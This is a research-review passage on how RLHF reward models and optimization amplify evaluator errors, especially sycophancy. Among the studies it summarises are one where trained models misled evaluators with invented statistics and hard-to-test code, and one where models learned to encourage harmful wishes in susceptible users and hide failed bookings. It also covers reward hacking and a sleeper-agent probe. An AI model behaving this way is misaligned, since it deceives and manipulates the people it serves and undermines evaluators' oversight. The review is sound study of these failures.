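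Wen and colleagues' programming experiment came fairly close to this. Their evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers used the two simplest available tests as the training reward. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between actual correctness and the evaluators' judgments. Like the evaluators, the reward missed errors that simple tests don't catch, and after training the evaluators accepted more wrong programs.

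### Gibberish with high scores

The stand-in clearly makes some errors that a human would not. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well such models judge answers. They had a language model write answers, then turned the answers into gibberish by swapping their tokens, the word fragments that make up the text, according to one of two fixed schemes. One scheme reinterpreted the tokens using another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model on the scores that the gibberish received.

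| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26-point lead implies that annotators would prefer the gibberish in all but about one in 200 billion comparisons. Random tokens score low, so the reward model doesn't simply overrate unfamiliar text. It took optimization to find the particular patterns that it does overrate.

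Ordinary RLHF would be much less likely to end up at gibberish. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, and their token swap made gibberish easy to reach for a model that was still writing normal sentences. Their result shows that a leading reward model has enormous errors, but it doesn't show that a typical policy will find them.

People may share an error that looks peculiar to machines. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that images altered to fool image-recognition networks also influence people. Only a test on people can settle whether they share an error that a system has found.

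### Reward-model overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of what happens when a policy optimizes a proxy too hard. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

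The gold score showed the rise and fall that Lambert describes. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty worked only like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. This conflicts with Lambert's more favourable view of the penalty, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on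 the training settings.

The falling curve is nearly the opposite of evidence that training exploits evaluators. The gold model takes the evaluators' place, so its score falls when the policy exploits errors in the reward model that the gold model doesn't share. Exploiting errors common to both models would have raised the gold score. If a policy exploited only the evaluators' own errors, their approval would keep rising along with the reward model's score, and a graph of the two would look like successful training.

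An earlier experiment did use live evaluators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. After moderate optimization, evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human examples. With much further optimization, however, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. People noticed this failure because they did not share the reward model's error. Stiennon and colleagues also describe previous work in which evaluators liked summaries that copied heavily from the source. The trained model produced summaries that those evaluators rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. In that case, the reward model seems to have learned the evaluators'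 own error.

More recent work suggests how much optimization a given set of preferences can support. In the mathematical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the real gain can be no larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. More data help slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40% if $p$ is close to 1. A curve of this general form fitted their experiments very well, but again a large reward model supplied the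 preferences.

Testing a stand-in on ordinary examples doesn't show how well it will hold up under optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges of creative writing that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a third model. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Similarly, in chess, Maia-3 predicts more human moves than its predecessors, but this alone doesn't show that traps trained against it work better on people.

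### When higher scores also please people

Developers want to predict how much of a gain in a proxy's score will carry over to human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that the average correlation between the proxy and human ratings isn't enough to predict this. Optimization concentrates on the outputs that the proxy scores highest, so the human gain depends on how people rate those outputs. Two proxies with the same overall correlation can differ greatly in how people rate their top-scoring outputs.

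They approximate the gain in human ratings by

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd$$

where $d$ is now the KL divergence itself. The coefficient $A$ measures how well the proxy and people agree overall. $B$ corrects for what happens as the selection begins to favour high-scoring outputs, and a negative $B$ means that the gain is levelling off. Both can be estimated before any optimization from a sample of outputs that several people have rated.

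Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on summaries, translations and stories that already had several human ratings each. In most tests, they used one person's ratings as a proxy for everyone else's. For summaries, the strongest shift towards high-scoring outputs raised the other people's ratings by an average of 0.215, and the forecast was off by 0.017. With the language model GPT-4o as the proxy, the gain was 0.068 and the forecast was off by an average of 0.012.

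These forecasts cover only gentle optimization, up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Even choosing the better of two answers usually exceeds that, with a divergence of about 0.19. The main tests also reweighted existing texts instead of training a model to write new ones. When the researchers trained a language model, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved, and they measured it with another reward model instead of asking people.

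Human ratings can also rise without the answers becoming more correct, because the proxy and the raters may share blind spots. Distinguishing this from an improvement in the answers requires tasks on which someone can check whether they are right.

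## How optimization enlarges a rater's bias

When a reward model shares its evaluators' blind spots, optimization can make the answers those evaluators overrate far more common than in the starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how this happens for sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat and add that the answer is probably yes. The model either endorses the belief or corrects it.

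### The optimal policy

RLHF rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model. The best possible trade-off between the two is the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimized model's probability for each answer is proportional to the answer's probability under the starting model times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength of optimization. It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight $\beta$ in the earlier RLHF objective, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$ here.

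This policy is optimal because, for any policy, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus $1/\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The divergence is zero for $\pi^*$ and positive for every other policy, so every other policy does worse.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and endorsing answers score 1 point higher than corrections. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the weight of endorsing answers by $e$, or about 2.72. Their weight rises from 0.30 to 0.82 while the weight of corrections stays at 0.70, so the optimized model endorses the belief 54% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the multiplier is 7.39 and the model endorses the belief 76% of the time.

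| Endorsing answers at the start | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 99.6% |

A low starting rate protects well against weak optimization but provides almost no protection against strong optimization. The last column may be the realistic one, because *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to a $\beta$ of 10 to 100. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of people prefer one of them, the optimal policy at a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

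*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how KL-penalized training can be read as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. On this reading, setting $\beta$ to 10 amounts to counting a single preference as ten independent pieces of evidence. If evaluators choose confident answers over equally accurate but less confident ones 60% of the time, the odds of a confident answer rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A confident tone that appeared in 30% of answers before training would appear in 96% afterward.

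Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two separately weighted terms, one that keeps the policy close to the starting model and one that keeps its answers varied. With enough weight on variety, a 60% preference for one kind of answer produces that kind roughly 60% of the time, so the bias remains but doesn't grow. But in their tests, a setting between this and ordinary RLHF worked best, because answer quality drops when the answers vary too much.

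### The covariance theorem

The main theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers any bounded property of an answer that one can express as a number $g(x,y)$, such as whether it endorses the user's belief. Training changes the average of that property by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

A property therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. This follows from the optimal policy, under which the new average of $g$ is a weighted average over the old answers, $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the old average, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives $\left(\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]\right)/Z$, whose numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$.

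If $g$ is 1 for endorsing answers and 0 for corrections, the covariance is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of endorsement and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over endorsing answers and over corrections. In the example with $\beta = 2$, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.34. Dividing by $Z = 2.92$ gives a 46 percentage point rise in the rate of endorsement, from 30% to 76%.

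The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model will hardly drift if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. A similar effect occurs in practical algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trains a model with GRPO and notes that a group of answers with nearly equal scores contributes little to training. But the table shows that a large enough $\beta$ can compensate for a small $p(1-p)$.

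The direction of the drift can also change with $\beta$. Under weak optimization, the drift favors whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one correction in a hundred is so good that it scores 3, while the other corrections score 0 and endorsing answers score 1. Starting from 30%, the endorsement rate rises to 49% at $\beta = 1$, but falls to 39% at $\beta = 2$ and below 10% at $\beta = 3$. The rate could instead fall and then rise if a few endorsing answers were extremely persuasive.

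### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by showing users only the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. If endorsing answers always outscore corrections, the user sees a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections. At a starting rate of 30%, best-of-4 selection shows an endorsing answer with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, the same as training with $\beta = 2$. At a starting rate of 1%, the probability is only 4% with best-of-4 but 63% with best-of-100.

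When endorsing answers win only some of the time, the change in any property $g$ is

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. The formula has the same structure as the theorem for training, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the exponential of its reward. It is also exact for real selection, whereas real training only approximates $\pi^*$.

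Selection does not change the model's weights, so the model still produces 30% endorsing answers and has learned nothing about its evaluators. The user, however, sees answers that fit the evaluators' errors much more closely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that an optimizer can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough. The formula for training likewise contains only starting probabilities, rewards and $\beta$. The calculation therefore supports the weak conclusion, that outputs come to fit evaluators' errors, but not the strong one.

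A sycophantic policy may tell users with opposite views that each of them is right. It only has to recognize the view in each prompt to do this, so it can look as though it is modelling people without having to predict where an evaluator will go wrong.

Wahi also computed an exact example with five possible answers, showing that the effect of a scorer's errors depends on how common the overrated answers are to begin with. When the scorer overrated two answers that were initially rare, best-of-$N$ selection first raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10 as $N$ increased. When the scorer overrated a worthless answer that the model already gave half the time, quality declined from the start. Flattery and false assurance are common in human text, so the second pattern may be more relevant to evaluators' blind spots.

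### When evaluators' errors favor agreement

The 1-point lead in the worked example was an assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that evaluators prefer an endorsing answer to a correction 73% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive when real preferences would produce a lead. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correction matter. For each such pair, one takes the probability $P$ that evaluators prefer the endorsing answer, converts it to log-odds, and averages over pairs:

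$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, $B$ equals the lead in average reward. Weak optimization then increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when $B$ is positive.

$B$ can be negative even when evaluators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so obnoxious that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

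Real preferences won't follow the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a lead remains if $B$ is large relative to the reward model's average error on these pairs. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the lead is at most 0.22 below $B$.

Random errors don't create a preference for either answer. If evaluators are evenly split between two answers and a random fifth of them press the wrong button, the votes remain evenly split. If 80% prefer the better answer, the same error rate lowers its share of the votes to 68%, which weakens the reward for quality but doesn't reverse it. Wahi adds that an error that raises every score equally is also harmless because the ranking stays the same.

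A systematic bias, by contrast, can matter even when it is small. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of all judgements come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing answer, an even split becomes 53%. That gives the soothing answer a reward lead of only 0.12, but optimizing with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies its odds by 3.3, which turns an even split into 77%. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers have no direct evidence that stress affects preference data in this way.

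A large workforce offers less protection than one might expect. If a thousand annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes chance errors average out more slowly but doesn't change the average bias.

Evaluators may favor agreement because they find an endorsing answer kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a company learns from users' reactions.

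*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public datasets of human preferences for a bias toward answers that agree with the user. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Evaluators | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
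|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they were the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. The last column's figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, is more worrying. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways. The negative figure for Community Alignment suggests that the same optimization could make a model less sycophantic with different evaluators. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, similarly concludes from the theorem that RLHF has no built-in tendency towards sycophancy, and that whether it increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the comparison data.

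Researchers have proposed the same explanation for other habits of language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favor familiar text, and that this is a major reason trained models give such similar answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, link the overuse of words such as "delve" to learning from human feedback.

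### Tests of the prediction

The theorems describe an ideal case. The result linking evaluators to reward assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to make full use of them. The policy result assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward stays fixed. In practice, reward models add their own errors, training may stop well short of the optimum, and developers may collect new comparisons during training. The percentages in the worked example are therefore not forecasts for a real model.

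Shapira and colleagues tested two parts of the account. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had language models write 64 endorsing answers and 64 corrections for each. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Each model gave endorsing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Some of the difference may be due to style, because the instructions for endorsing answers also tended to produce a more encouraging tone.

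They then applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and decreased on prompts where corrections had. Since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, this mainly shows that its preferences among one model's answers carry over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, as one would expect if the reward favored agreement overall.

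Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how a bias grew during training, using an AI judge in place of human evaluators. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a grading guide that emphasized it and another with a guide that emphasized its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The steady growth fits the theory, but the effect is modest even though the researchers picked values likely to reveal it. Twenty randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

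### A correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also propose a way to stop optimization from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every endorsing answer. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is exactly 1 point, which cancels the lead and returns the endorsement rate to the starting model's 30%. The correction does not lower the rate any further. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected one is the closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum in KL divergence, so by that measure it keeps as much as possible of what RLHF taught the model.

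Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so developers could use a single value that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average. Either way, they need to know that the user's belief is false and have a reliable way to detect agreement with it. An answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and a policy may learn to exploit whatever the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

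Changing the reward model itself has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five public reward models stopped preferring the correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, this happened in 22% to 55% of cases. Removing the internal signal associated with agreement reduced one model's rate on another test from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised a different model's rate on arithmetic problems from 75.6% to 88.7%.

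### The same formula in games

The formula for the optimal policy also applies to a game program that maximizes its winnings with a KL penalty. Against the opponent who leans towards rock, paper earns 0.10 per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.10. If the program starts from uniform random play, the optimal policy chooses paper 67% of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 99% at $\beta = 50$. Optimization can likewise turn a small bias in evaluators into a behavior that a language model shows in nearly every response.

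Game researchers have used this kind of formula to keep programs close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a method that penalizes a program for departing from a model trained to imitate human players, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) developed it further for Diplomacy, a strategy game for several players. The heavier the penalty, the more the program plays like the imitation model and the less it follows its own estimate of which moves are best.

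The lead that endorsing answers have corresponds to the best response's gain over equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, this gain is 0.10 per game. Nobody can calculate it for odds chess, because equilibrium play is unknown. Leela's advantage over Komodo Dragon at knight odds is at best a rough indication of the gain, since Komodo Dragon doesn't play an equilibrium strategy either.

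## Evidence that feedback training wins unearned approval

Approval is unearned when evaluators accept more of a model's answers even though no more of them are right. Detecting it requires tasks with checkable answers and evaluators who don't know which answers are right. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known experiment of this kind at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They found a lot of unearned approval, but other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the experiment.

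### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

The experiment trained one model on reading and another on programming. The reading model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and write an argument for its choice. The programming model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples and then optimized them with PPO.

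The reading task used two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming task used the two simple tests as its reward.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing platform Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

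| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

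The figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. Accepting a wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while accepting a right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, both rose by about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right ones fell by about 5. (Both are shares of all answers, and the calculation assumes that correctness stayed exactly the same.)

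The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, which rules out a few gullible people as the source of the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and the false positive rate increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

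Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In an answer about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

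In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but an evaluator could easily find its error. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the program. The weak conclusion predicts this result, because the reward and the evaluators relied on similar tests.

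Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the RLHF model, the best version of the probe did hardly better than chance. The model may not have internally represented its programs as faulty, or the probe may have been tuned to the wrong pattern.

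### Passages missing from training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They had wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI evaluators, but when they reran the reading task, they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

They traced the problem to missing text. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In their check, GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to settle the question in 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments sound more convincing. The shortened passages may still have held some clues, because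 correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which was too long for Llama 2, so they used the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions so that it could distinguish verified from unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Reward increased along with accuracy, and the reward hacking disappeared.

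This is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, but it covers only one of the three settings, and several things changed at once. To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and the earlier fall must have depended on the older model or its instructions.

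Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, so they conclude that it is absent from the ablation. But approval can be unearned even if accuracy doesn't fall. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the policy is getting better at something other than being right. They also didn't have people judge the repaired model's answers, about 28% of which were wrong, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have found those wrong answers more convincing than the wrong answers before training.

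The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. A 384-token limit cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. The same limit applied to the program, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage from the reward model as a deliberate choice. They argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long text, and they wanted the reward model to have a similar weakness. They add that they didn't prompt the model to deceive people or reward it for doing so, and that many companies also shorten texts during training. They concede that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable. Chandna and colleagues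 object that the judges in the earlier research behind this design had help, such as a tool for verifying quotations, and that Wen and colleagues never mention the choice in their paper. An appendix does omit the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand.

This dispute doesn't undermine the finding that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. The reading experiment shows that training on a reward that can't check facts can produce arguments that mislead people even when those people can check the facts. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this, because a developer would normally give both models the text they need. The dispute weakens the programming result less, although that experiment used a fixed rule as its reward instead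 of a learned reward model. Chandna and colleagues have shown that training with a general reward model can greatly improve accuracy when the facts are available.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A finished model's faults are also weak evidence of what feedback training contributed, because the model may have had them before that training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it was too accommodating in personal advice.

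After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction that optimization can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the preferences.

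But these results don't completely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger language models that had already gone through preference training, so the smaller models may have inherited some of its effects. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data also showed more of an internal pattern associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones did. The preference training learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model that repeatedly scores new answers, so the study provides little evidence about strong optimization against a reward model.

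### Why user feedback differs from annotator feedback

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say that training on users' feedback has already done so in real products. They distinguish this user feedback sharply from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF.

An annotator usually follows written guidelines and judges an answer to someone else's question. The developer can check annotators' work and drop those who do it badly. A user judges an answer to their own question, often on impulse, and may like it because it flatters them or because its harm isn't apparent yet. User feedback is cheap and plentiful, but it comes from an uneven sample because users react only when they feel like it.

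A model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model normally has no information about its annotator, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. A conversation with a user may reveal their opinions, mood and weaknesses, and training can then reward different tactics for different people. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are less protected from this kind of targeting.

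The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed provide weak evidence of the difference. Chatbot Arena users preferred more agreeable answers by 7.8 percentage points when stakes were low and by 16.3 points when they were high. Among HH-RLHF crowdworkers, the preference fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 points at high stakes. These figures include cases in which agreement was appropriate.

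### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns directly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, with language models playing the users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through safety training and mostly behaved well. They repeatedly collected feedback on the latest version of the model, then trained it with KTO, a method that can learn from ratings of single answers, without needing pairs.

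| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the dangers |
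| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by cues in the background information about each user, even when that information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

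A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat it differently from other users. If the model had to give everyone the same answer, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and put off the other 98%, so training would discourage it. A model that can distinguish the groups can win the approval of the 2% without losing any from the rest. It can't do this with annotators it can't tell apart.

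Countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no worse than the original model's.

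The main weakness of this study is that all the users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward bad behavior, and Williams and colleagues call the risky-action setting unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and target susceptible users if they exist, but not how many people would react this way. The researchers argue that a small number would be enough.

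### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

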